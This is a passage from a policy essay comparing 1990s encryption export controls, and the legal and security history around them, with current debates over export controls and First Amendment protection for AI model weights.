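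Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work by Hoffman and colleagues. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold PGP at the time. These ties are a reason to be careful with their interpretation, but the count is easy to check because they listed the products in an appendix. A more serious limitation is that they counted products, not users, so a program with ten customers counted the same as one with ten million. They judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average, having bought or downloaded a number of them over the years, but reported no systematic tests. The Commerce Department and the NSA had warned in a 1996 study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, that some foreign products might be less secure than advertised and that customers had no way of telling.

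*A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 survey and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Hardly any had appeared in the 1999 survey. The paper describes both totals as lower bounds and, like the earlier survey, relied largely on claims from the makers' websites.

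According to Schneier and colleagues, the 1999 survey showed that export controls on encryption products "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". A count of products can't show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. There might even have been fewer. Advisers to the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat, a German company founded four years earlier, had entered internet banking successfully because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By then it had half of the European market. The surveys do support the narrower conclusion that a foreign government, company or criminal gang that wanted strong encryption in 1999 had plenty of suppliers.

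The US government responded that a control could work without being perfect. The Bureau of Export Administration argued in 2001 that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, and that the countries able to make sophisticated products mostly shared American security concerns. This argument had some merit. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. Their previous agreement had left mass-market software uncontrolled. But each government still applied its own rules, and nine months later the United States announced much looser ones.

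### Weak encryption as the default

The surveys contain little information about people who never looked for encryption and used whatever came with their software. The controls probably affected these people most. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. Both agencies helped run the controls, so they had little reason to exaggerate the harm to users.

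Export controls probably weakened encryption for Americans because companies wanted to sell a single version of their products worldwide. The computer industry told Congress that it was impractical to develop one product for Americans and another for everyone else. A single version had to meet the export limit, so American customers got weak encryption too, or none. Some companies, notably the makers of web browsers, did make two versions, and mainly foreigners got the weak one. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a workaround called WebSecure. It diverted traffic from browsers limited to 40-bit keys through its own programs, which used 128-bit keys. A bank could buy such a product for its customers, but few individuals would have known that they needed one.

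Licensing statistics do not capture the effect of export controls on product design. In the 2000 fiscal year the Commerce Department processed 1,094 applications to export encryption, approved 842, denied nine and returned the rest without a decision. The controls could still have had a large effect despite the few denials, because a company that knows the limit will usually design its product to fit and never apply to export anything stronger.

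In 1996, a National Research Council committee that included lawyers, computer scientists and people with intelligence experience concluded that widespread private use of cryptography was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It recommended that the government allow exports of DES and progressively relax the controls, but not abolish them. If the committee was right, the controls could only delay the spread of strong encryption.

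Nobody has measured how much the export controls delayed the spread of encryption. Computers of the time were also slow, most customers were not asking for security, and RSA, the best-known public-key method, was patented until September 2000. Most web pages did not load over encrypted connections until about 2017, long after the rules had eased, so the controls were clearly not the only obstacle. It seems safer to say they contributed to weak defaults in the 1990s than to blame them for the whole delay.

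Schneier and colleagues made a similar argument in 2016 about proposals to force companies to build backdoors into encryption. They argued that smart criminals would switch to foreign products, while people who had never thought about government surveillance, or did not mind it enough to switch, would be left with weakened ones. A restriction on model weights could work the same way if attackers could get models elsewhere.

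### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

The controls also faced a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper explaining it. He sued after the State Department told him he needed a licence.

A federal district court ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring them to get a government licence before exporting it was therefore a prior restraint on speech. Such a scheme can survive only with strict safeguards, and this one had no firm deadlines, no judicial review and almost no limit on officials' discretion. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly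 a tool, since most people who used encryption code wanted to protect their messages, not discuss cryptography.

The majority opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 and agreed to rehear the case before a larger bench. After the new export rules appeared in January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original panel, and the next month the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his code. The government changed the rules before any higher court could decide whether the old ones were constitutional.

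Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export the programs, but not to export a textbook chapter containing encryption code. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said the government could still regulate what code does if it showed that the harm was real and that the regulation would directly reduce it. The court did not decide whether the old or new export rules were valid, and returned the case to the lower court to consider the new ones.

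*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code, the machine-readable form that a compiler produces, when programmers use them to communicate. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the code did to DVDs. Of the three cases often summed up as "code is speech", this is the only one that produced a lasting appeals ruling on whether a restriction could stand, and the publisher lost.

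A more recent ruling is less friendly to publishers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns with 3D printers, challenged a New Jersey law against giving such files to unlicensed residents. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it speech. She wrote that courts should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how and why they use the code, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not give enough of these details. The docket of *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the company asked the Supreme Court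 to hear the case in August and that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. The justices have not yet said whether they will hear it.

### Whether weights are speech

No appeals court has ruled on model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the encryption cases do not protect them. He reads *Bernstein* as holding only that something can be both code and speech. The court treated source code as speech because people write it partly for other people to read. Weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot understand by looking at them, and people distribute them mainly for computers to run. He compares them to object code, which programmers rarely read to find out how a program works.

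Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which nobody can read at a glance either. He replies that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something and only incidentally as a description of the world. He allows two exceptions. First, a restriction might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because it comes as object code. But most users reach models through a company's service and do not need the weights. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest, though the government could still win if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the message.

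The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) made the civil-society case about a week earlier, in comments to the NTIA. CDT concedes that people cannot read weights directly and that this may matter in court, but argues that weights may be more expressive than encryption code. Weights reflect the enormous amount of human writing and imagery used in training, and anyone with suitable software can "read" them by running the model to produce text and images for study, art or business. The First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak, so a court could protect the user even if neither the developer nor the model counts as a speaker.

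This seems a better argument for a right to use models than for a right to publish weights. If a government blocked a release but left the hosted version running, most users could still receive the same text. The block would be a greater burden on people who need to run a model privately or want an altered version that no company will host. Researchers may have the strongest claim under the Third Circuit's test. A researcher who sends colleagues a small poisoned model to demonstrate how poisoning works is communicating a finding to people who will examine it, which is more clearly communication than offering a general-purpose assistant for download. The recent experiments in which language models partly decoded other models' weights support this claim a little, but they do not show that people use weights to communicate with one another.

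The two sides are closer on how the government would have to design a licensing system. CDT thinks a court would probably treat a licence for publishing weights as a prior restraint, and that the system would almost certainly fail in court without clear criteria, deadlines and quick access to a judge. Mark and Scher (2025) favour restricting dangerous models. In *Governing AI R&D*, they doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, but think courts would probably uphold licensing with procedural safeguards even if it does. They expect restricting AI research papers to be far harder, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

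A legal system that protected papers and source code but not finished products would have given the government almost no control over encryption, because a paper was enough to rebuild the product. The same system could leave the government with considerable power over AI models.

### Rebuilding a cipher and rebuilding a model

A cipher is a short set of instructions, so once it is published, a few competent programmers with ordinary computers can write a compatible version, probably within weeks. The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier presented his Blowfish cipher in 1993, and by 1999 at least 36 foreign products used it. Keeping a cipher secret did little to prevent copying either. The American company RSA Data Security kept its RC4 cipher as a trade secret until somebody posted the code anonymously in 1994. By 1999 the Finnish company Data Fellows was selling software with an RC4-compatible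 cipher and a 128-bit key, while American companies were exporting browsers that used RC4 with a 40-bit key.

Developers also publish papers about AI models, but understanding a paper is not enough to produce the model without chips, data and money. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training took about 31 million chip-hours, more than nine times as many as the whole Llama 2 series. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $62 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The strongest models of 2026 cost considerably more. Distillation can reduce the cost, but a laboratory still needs a large computing cluster.

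These costs give governments a means of control that they never had with encryption, where the equivalent in the 1990s would have been to control personal computers and mathematics textbooks. Only a few companies design and manufacture the most advanced chips, and a large cluster is hard to hide. SiliconANGLE reported that Amodei's proposals of July 2026 concentrate on this stage. Besides the safety tests, they include export controls on powerful chips and measures against large-scale distillation.

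Foreign availability still matters, but frontier models have far fewer suppliers than encryption had. In 1999, 512 companies in at least 67 countries outside the United States made or distributed encryption products, and no government could have negotiated with them all. Only a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, can train a model near the frontier, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the supply. But a single company that publishes a strong model supplies the whole world. American restrictions on American weights will not keep a capability from anyone who can download an equally good Chinese model, just as the limit on American browsers did not stop German banks from buying from Brokat.

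### Control before and after publication

Once a model's weights are public, copies spread as easily as copies of PGP did, however much the training cost. The Bureau of Export Administration acknowledged that controls were harder to enforce on open-source encryption than on proprietary products. A company told the bureau that controls were unenforceable for sales over the internet, because sellers could not verify who the buyers were. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, other people continued it as VeraCrypt in France, CipherShed in Germany and zuluCrypt in Tanzania. According to the Harvard Law Review, today's export rules make an exception for software that is already widely distributed.

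After a model is published, a government can still stop large companies from hosting it or bar its own agencies from using it. This may reduce casual use, much as the encryption controls affected people who used the default software. But these measures will not stop someone who has kept a copy from using it, so a control meant to keep a dangerous capability from determined people has to take effect before release.

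The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter*, which a group of civil-society organisations and researchers sent to the Commerce Department in March 2024, warned that broad export controls on weights might be impractical and have serious drawbacks. The warning about practicality is clearly right for models that are already public, but less clearly so for a model that exists only on its developer's servers, if the developer can keep it there.

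Alec Muffett, a security engineer who has worked with Unix since the 1980s, doubts that developers can keep model weights secret. His undated essay *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* responds to a report advising AI companies to limit the number of copies of their weights, restrict staff access and guard against insiders. He considers this good advice for a personnel database but useless for frontier models. In his view, similar restrictions have already failed three times, with Unix source code, cryptography, and copyrighted music and films. AT&T let universities have the Unix source code under severe legal restrictions, but the universities largely ignored them, and enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code. This went on from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a free replacement, became good enough to make the secrecy irrelevant. Muffett thinks AI is moving faster. Less than two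 years after the first leak of a major company's model, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. He concludes that companies and countries that publish will beat those that rely on secrecy.

His examples mostly concern things their owners had already distributed to many people. AT&T sent its source code to universities, record companies sold discs to millions of customers, and cryptographers published their ciphers. The first leaked model was Meta's original LLaMA, whose weights Meta had been sending to approved researchers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the model with 671 billion weights itself. These examples do not show that a company cannot protect a file it keeps on a few of its own systems, although a well-resourced intelligence service might well steal one.

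Restrictions can also hold for a long time. AT&T's restrictions on Unix lasted about 20 years before programmers, working on their own computers, produced a good enough replacement. Building a rival to a frontier model takes a large cluster, but competitors can afford one and are only months behind, so good security will probably protect a lead of months rather than decades. Muffett is right that such a short lead is a poor foundation for lasting commercial dominance. The lead may still be worth having if the model can find flaws in widely used software, because many of them can be repaired in a few months.

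In a one-line response to Rozenshtein's article, Muffett predicted that people would be printing model weights on T-shirts by 2026. Protesters in the 1990s printed RSA encryption code on T-shirts, but that code was only a few lines long. A model with 70 billion weights, printed at four characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, would fill about 93 million pages.

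## Strong and weakened encryption: effects on crime and on security

Supporters of the export controls warned that strong encryption would help criminals, while opponents warned that weak encryption would leave everyone else exposed. Both were partly right. Criminals adopted encryption, slowly at first, and in 2025 American police could not read the messages in more than nine out of ten wiretaps where they encountered it. The weak keys that companies had built for export still endangered web traffic in 2016.

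### Encrypted evidence in the 1990s

The Clinton administration argued that criminals used encryption to hide their activities, but it was unwilling to list cases in which encryption had obstructed the police (Garfinkel, 1997, *Encryption expert revises views*). Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who supported controls, looked for such cases with William Baugh of the defence contractor SAIC. From February 1997 they e-mailed a questionnaire to a mailing list for investigators of high-tech crime, another for intelligence specialists, and numerous individuals in law enforcement. They also asked the FBI and talked to investigators they knew, some outside the United States.

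In their *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) said that encryption had not stopped most of the investigations they had heard about. Some suspects handed over their keys. In other cases police found the key on a disk, guessed the password, or relied on printed copies, witnesses and hidden microphones. Japanese police found a floppy disk with the key to the records of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that gassed the Tokyo subway in 1995. The password of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, was his Russian code name. But encryption did stop a few investigations, including two into thefts of intellectual property, and it delayed others by months or years. Breaking into the files sometimes cost an agency hundreds of thousands of dollars.

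The published version of the study, Denning and Baugh's *Encryption and Evolving Technologies* (1998), put the worldwide total at 500 criminal cases or more by extrapolating from one agency's estimate for one year. The FBI's computer forensics team estimated that it had encountered encryption in 5–6% of about 2,000 cases in 1996, or just over 100. Denning and Baugh applied the 5% to their own rough guess at how many computers other police forces examined, which gave 250 to 500 cases in the United States and 500 to 1,000 worldwide.

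They expected the number of cases involving encryption to grow by 50 to 100% a year. At that rate, 500 such cases in 1996 would have become between 1,700 and 4,000 by 1999. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (Denning, 1997) reports that the FBI's headquarters laboratory encountered encryption in 2% of 350 cases in 1994 and 5–6% of 500 cases in 1996. The number of encryption cases there therefore grew about fourfold in two years, which is faster than 50% a year.

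Nobody seems to have checked the worldwide total, but the FBI began collecting proper figures in April 1998. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) reports that 12 of the first 299 examinations, or 4%, involved encryption. Five times as many involved ordinary passwords. The earlier estimate may have been too high, or computers may have spread to criminals who did not know how to use encryption. The number of encryption cases could still have been rising, since police were examining more computers.

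The study changed Denning's mind. She told Garfinkel that she no longer had a position on what the government should do, and that data on how cases turned out was needed first. The findings are more credible because she had expected encryption to be a bigger obstacle. But the study left out intelligence cases, which were classified, and nearly all its evidence came from computers that police had already seized. Police can ask the owner of a seized computer for the key, but they can't ask someone whose telephone they are secretly tapping. The FBI had been unable to help with five requests to decrypt intercepted communications in 1995 and 12 in 1996.

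Police also benefited from poor products. AccessData, a company that broke into files for police and for businesses that had lost their keys, succeeded with 80–85% of common commercial software, usually by finding a weakness outside the cipher. Denning and Baugh expected this success rate to fall as vendors improved their products. They also predicted that many criminals would use only the encryption that came with popular products.

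### The wiretap count since 2001

For a long time, official wiretap reports showed few cases of encryption blocking police. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre at George Mason University, found that police encountered encryption in 147 of the 32,539 wiretaps reported from 2001 to 2014. They failed to decipher 15 of these, none before 2012. In 2015 the number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption fell from 22 to seven, although state courts authorised 21% more wiretaps, according to The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016). The FBI was then warning that encryption increasingly blocked its investigations, but Amy Hess, its head of science and technology, conceded that it had done a "really bad job collecting empirical data", as quoted in The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*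 (2015).

The latest U.S. Courts report, *Wiretap Report 2025*, records encryption in 525 of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised. Police could not decipher the messages in 486 of those, or more than nine in ten, compared with about one in ten between 2001 and 2014. There were more encrypted wiretaps in 2024, at 608, but there were also more wiretaps overall. The encrypted share rose from 22% in 2023 to 26% in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

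Much of the change probably came from ordinary products, as Denning and Baugh had predicted. WhatsApp, for example, turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users in 2016, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message. Drug dealers who used the app got strong encryption without having to know what it was.

The reports have large gaps. They exclude wiretaps for foreign intelligence, and in 2025 prosecutors had sent no data on 329 of the authorised wiretaps. They also do not count phones that police seized but could not unlock, or wiretaps that police never requested because they expected to hear nothing useful. Judges authorised 58% fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2015, and encryption may be one reason. Its importance is hard to judge because U.S. Courts attributes much of the latest fall to other causes, such as a backlog that the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared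 the year before.

The reports also don't show whether police solved the case anyway. Denning and Baugh asked for this information in 1997, along with the type of encryption and the cost of getting round it. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3% in 2025, to 5,633, so wiretaps remain useful. But an unreadable wiretap may mean anything from a minor nuisance to an unsolved murder, and the annual totals don't distinguish between them.

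### EncroChat and Sky ECC

European police have much better evidence of what some criminals were hiding, because they managed to read it. EncroChat sold encrypted phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription. Users could wipe a phone by entering a special PIN, and the company's helpdesk could wipe it remotely after an arrest. French gendarmes began investigating the company in 2017 after repeatedly finding its phones during operations against organised crime. They learned that the service ran on servers in France, and in 2020 they used what they call a technical device to get past the encryption.

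Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports that, three years after the takedown, investigators had analysed more than 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 users. Police in many countries had made 6,558 arrests and seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, and authorities had seized or frozen almost €900 million.

Belgian, French and Dutch police did the same to a rival service, Sky ECC, in March 2021. They collected about a billion messages from 70,000 phones (Oerlemans and Royer, 2023, *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation*). Almost five years after the Belgian operation began, courts had convicted more than 1,200 people in the resulting cases, according to Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*. Most were drug cases, but investigators also identified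 lawyers and an employee of the Antwerp prosecutor's office among the suspects. Prosecutors still use the messages, and in July 2026 Eurojust (2026) announced a new operation to coordinate investigations in the Western Balkans based on them. According to SecurityWeek, the FBI went further with a service called ANOM, distributing the phones to criminals itself and monitoring their messages.

These operations show that organised criminals used strong encryption heavily. They don't show how much crime encryption caused, since the same gangs could have smuggled cocaine with ordinary phones and more caution. The police successes are also a biased sample, because agencies publicise the services they penetrate and outsiders can't count the ones they fail to penetrate. Even with EncroChat, police got their first readable messages three years after the investigation began.

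Police could read these messages largely because a company ran each service. They could find the company's servers and tamper with its software, and a successful operation exposed tens of thousands of users at once. This also raises privacy objections, because police collect everyone's messages before they know who has committed a crime. Two people who exchange files encrypted with PGP don't rely on such a company, so police must gain access to one of their computers or persuade one of them to talk.

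### How weak an export-grade key was

"Export-grade" encryption used keys short enough for the American government to allow its sale abroad. An attacker who tries a billion keys a second needs at most $2^n / 10^9$ seconds to find an $n$-bit key. That is about 1,100 seconds, or 18 minutes, for a 40-bit key, 2.3 years for a 56-bit key, and about $10^{22}$ years for a 128-bit key. The average search takes half as long.

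In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, used 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Denning gives their combined speed as 100 billion keys an hour, or about 28 million a second. By July 1998 a team funded by the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built a machine that tested almost 100 billion keys a second. It cost less than $250,000 and found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. It could have tried every 40-bit key in 11 seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken about $10^{20}$ years.

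An attacker breaks an RSA public key by factoring a large number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. This is much faster than trying every possible value, so a 512-bit export-grade RSA key is far weaker than a 128-bit symmetric key. By 2015 anyone could factor a 512-bit RSA key for about $100 (Adrian 2016, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*).

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

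When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the server first agree on which ciphers to use. The protocols for doing this, SSL and its successor TLS, date from the years of export controls, so they included export-grade options for foreign customers. After the rules changed in January 2000, hardly anyone needed these options, but many servers still supported them because the usual advice was to support every cipher in case an old browser needed it.

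In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, intercepts a browser's request for a normal RSA connection and changes it to a request for an export-grade one. The server replies with a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it did not request an export-grade connection, but bugs in Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome caused those browsers to accept it. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything sent between the browser and the server.

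Logjam, which followed in May, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. This time the flaw was in the TLS protocol itself, so it affected every modern browser. Attackers could also do most of the work in advance, because many servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After about a week of computation on that prime, they could break each new connection in less than a minute.

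The DROWN attack, published in March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol that modern browsers had stopped using. A server was vulnerable if it still accepted SSLv2 connections, or if it shared a key with another server that did. The attacker records many modern connections, then sends thousands of specially altered messages to the server that accepts SSLv2 and uses its replies to work out the secret of one recorded connection. Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016), in *DROWN*, did this in under eight hours with $440 of rented computing, even though the victim's browser never used an export-grade cipher.

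The table shows the share of web servers at risk when each attack became public. The figures come from internet-wide scans. Those for FREAK are from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), those for Logjam are from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), and those for DROWN are from Aviram and colleagues. Adrian supplied the DROWN figure for popular sites. A trusted server is one whose certificate browsers accept.

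| Attack | Published | All secure web servers | Trusted servers | Top million sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

Server operators fixed FREAK much faster than DROWN. The share of trusted servers vulnerable to FREAK fell to 6.5% within a week and 1.8% within about a year. More than three weeks after DROWN was announced, 28% of all secure web servers were still vulnerable to it, down only five percentage points.

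These figures measure exposure, and nobody has shown that criminals stole much this way. The researchers who found DROWN knew of no earlier attacks that had used it. The export rules were not the only cause, since FREAK also needed browser bugs and all three attacks worked only where server operators had left obsolete options switched on. But without the rules there would have been no reason to design the weak options. The government had meant them for foreigners, but they still put Americans at risk 15 years after it relaxed the rules. Two US government sites, senate.gov and usajobs.gov, were among the popular sites that still accepted export-grade keys a week after FREAK became public.

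### What strong encryption was worth

The best-known estimate of the benefits concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that replaced DES. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) gives a headline figure of about $250 billion over roughly 20 years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran the competition to choose AES, commissioned the study.

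The estimate is based on a survey of organisations that use encryption and companies that build it into hardware and software. Leech and colleagues took the 12 sectors of the economy with at least ten respondents each, from agriculture to entertainment, and estimated the benefits for those sectors as a whole (quoted in Schneier 2019, *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*). They then compared the total, in 2017 values, with the $127 million that the programme had cost NIST, which gave a ratio of 1,976 to 1.

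Ten respondents are very few to represent American agriculture or retailing. The study's most conservative ratio, which MeriTalk also reports, is 29 to 1. If that ratio uses the same costs, the benefit is about $3.7 billion, so the estimate depends greatly on how far one trusts the extrapolation. The programme looks like a good investment on either estimate. But the study estimates the value of a common standard, and companies without AES would have used another cipher, probably Triple DES or another strong one already on sale. The study doesn't measure what the country gained by relaxing export controls.

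The popular claim that the policy change announced in 1999 made internet commerce possible has a similar problem, because commerce was already growing quickly. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $610 million in 1998 and $1.64 billion in 1999. In a 2024 talk, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, made a critical version of the claim. She argued that strong encryption had allowed online commerce and corporate databases to grow, and with them mass surveillance by companies. Daniel Bernstein, whose lawsuit had challenged the encryption controls, replied that commerce was booming before they ended. By his account, 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA.

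Bernstein concluded that the controls had limited the security of online commerce but not its growth. One company's sales don't show what would have happened after 2000, when breaking a 512-bit key became steadily cheaper. Still, he is probably right that customers would have kept shopping, as they have through many other security failures. Strong encryption did make online shopping safer, but it is much harder to defend the claim that it made online shopping possible.

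### Concealment and capability

Overall, the spread of strong encryption has turned out well, or at least much better than its opponents feared. Advocates of publishing model weights can fairly point out that officials predicted serious harm and that for many years the officials' own statistics showed little of it. But most of the reasons for this outcome are specific to encryption.

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A bank that encrypts its records becomes harder to rob without making its neighbours less safe. Criminals can use encryption to conceal their activities and avoid arrest, but they don't learn from it how to commit a crime. The main exception is extortion. Denning and Baugh heard of employees who encrypted their company's data and demanded money for the key, apparently without success, and ransomware gangs have since made a business of it. But even these gangs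 have to break into a victim's computers before they can encrypt the data.

A capable model can help an attacker break into a system, but it can also help the victim find the flaw first. Which side gains more depends on who uses the model better and how quickly people repair the flaws they find. The history of encryption does not settle this question, so anyone who expects open weights to turn out as well as encryption did needs evidence about attacks and defences that involve models.

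Police also had ways around encryption that may not exist for a downloaded model. Like closed models, EncroChat and Sky ECC ran on a company's servers, where somebody could watch the traffic. An open-weight model on a private computer is more like PGP. Police can still seize the computer afterwards, which was often enough to get evidence of a crime but is less help in preventing one.

The harm from export-grade keys has no easy parallel in withholding model weights either. Because browsers and servers shared one protocol, an attacker could force both to use its weakest option, which endangered people who had never chosen those keys. A developer who withholds a model does not add a weakness to anyone else's software. Defenders may lose a useful tool, as the signatories of the Microsoft letter argue, but that is a different kind of harm. A closer parallel to the export rules would be a law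 requiring developers to build a deliberate flaw into models that hospitals and banks rely on, in the hope that only the government would use it.

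## Export controls on hacking tools and on AI models, 2013 to 2026

Governments turned to export controls again in 2013, this time to keep spyware away from repressive states. Hacking tools are a closer analogy to capable AI models than encryption is, because they can do harm directly and defenders need the same techniques in their daily work. The first wording of the controls covered much of that defensive work, and negotiators took four years to correct it. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A specialist who had helped correct the 2013 wording accused the government of repeating the mistake.

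### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who had coordinated their encryption controls in the 1990s, added rules on "intrusion software". They had in mind products such as FinFisher, spyware that its maker marketed to secret police agencies and that infected computers through weaknesses in how other programs update. People involved in the negotiations told contributors to Just Security, a law and policy website, that they had not meant to restrict the exploits that security researchers use.

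The rules defined intrusion software as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Most exploits fit this definition. The members controlled equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes technical know-how. A researcher could therefore send a colleague abroad an exploit without a licence, but perhaps not the program that generated it or an explanation of how to write another.

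Plenty of harmless software also fits the definition, as Bratus, Capelis and colleagues showed in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014). Microsoft's Detours library intercepts a running program and changes what it does, and engineers use it to monitor and repair software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the way Windows ran. Bratus and colleagues worried even more about the controls on tools, because researchers were learning to generate exploits automatically to find out which bugs most needed fixing.

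They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's administrator. This definition fits spyware well, since spyware that sends nothing back is of little use. But permission depends on who is using a program and on whom, and a security tester who has permission can run the same code as a secret policeman who does not.

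### The US proposal of 2015 and the rule of 2021

The Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in May 2015. Companies would have needed a licence to export the listed items anywhere except Canada. The department would normally have refused licences for products that included rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The department also counted unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as controlled technology.

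Security companies and researchers objected that they exchange such research across borders every day, often within hours of an attack. Google told the department that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Under export law, sharing technology with a foreign colleague counts as an export even within the same building, so the company might have needed some of those licences for its own engineers. The proposal did not restrict published research, so a researcher could post the details of a flaw for everyone, including attackers, without a licence, but might need one to send them privately to the foreign company that could fix it.

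The department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security, joined the American delegation as a technical expert. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the control on software to tools that generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software.

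The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, effective the following March. Companies can send most of the controlled items to most countries without a licence. They generally still need one for government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and whenever they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item to break into a system without its owner's permission. The rule therefore depends partly on how a tool will be used, as well as on how it works.

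The controls' effect on spyware sales is hard to judge because sellers and their customers keep their dealings secret. The controls did give European authorities rules to enforce. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after a leak of its files had exposed its customers. In 2023, after FinFisher had collapsed, prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But a licence requirement only stops sales that the licensing government wants to stop. Israel, which is not a member of the arrangement, approved exports of the NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

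Spyware is also easier to control than most software. Apple and Google repair the flaws it relies on, so the seller has to keep finding new ones. If a customer loses the seller's support, the spyware soon stops working on up-to-date phones. An open-weight model keeps working without its developer's support.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. Its rule created an entry on the Commerce Department's control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. That is about 2.6 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

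The rule excluded all published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, so the controls would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. Officials had therefore included foreign availability in the definition of what was controlled, whereas President Clinton had told officials to disregard it for encryption.

A forum essay, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that it is contradictory to restrict closed models and leave most open ones alone. The exclusion has a practical reason, since requiring a licence to export something anyone can download would achieve nothing. The difficulty is that a developer with an unreleased model would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in, say, India, but could have published them worldwide without one. The 2015 proposal had treated research on software flaws the same way.

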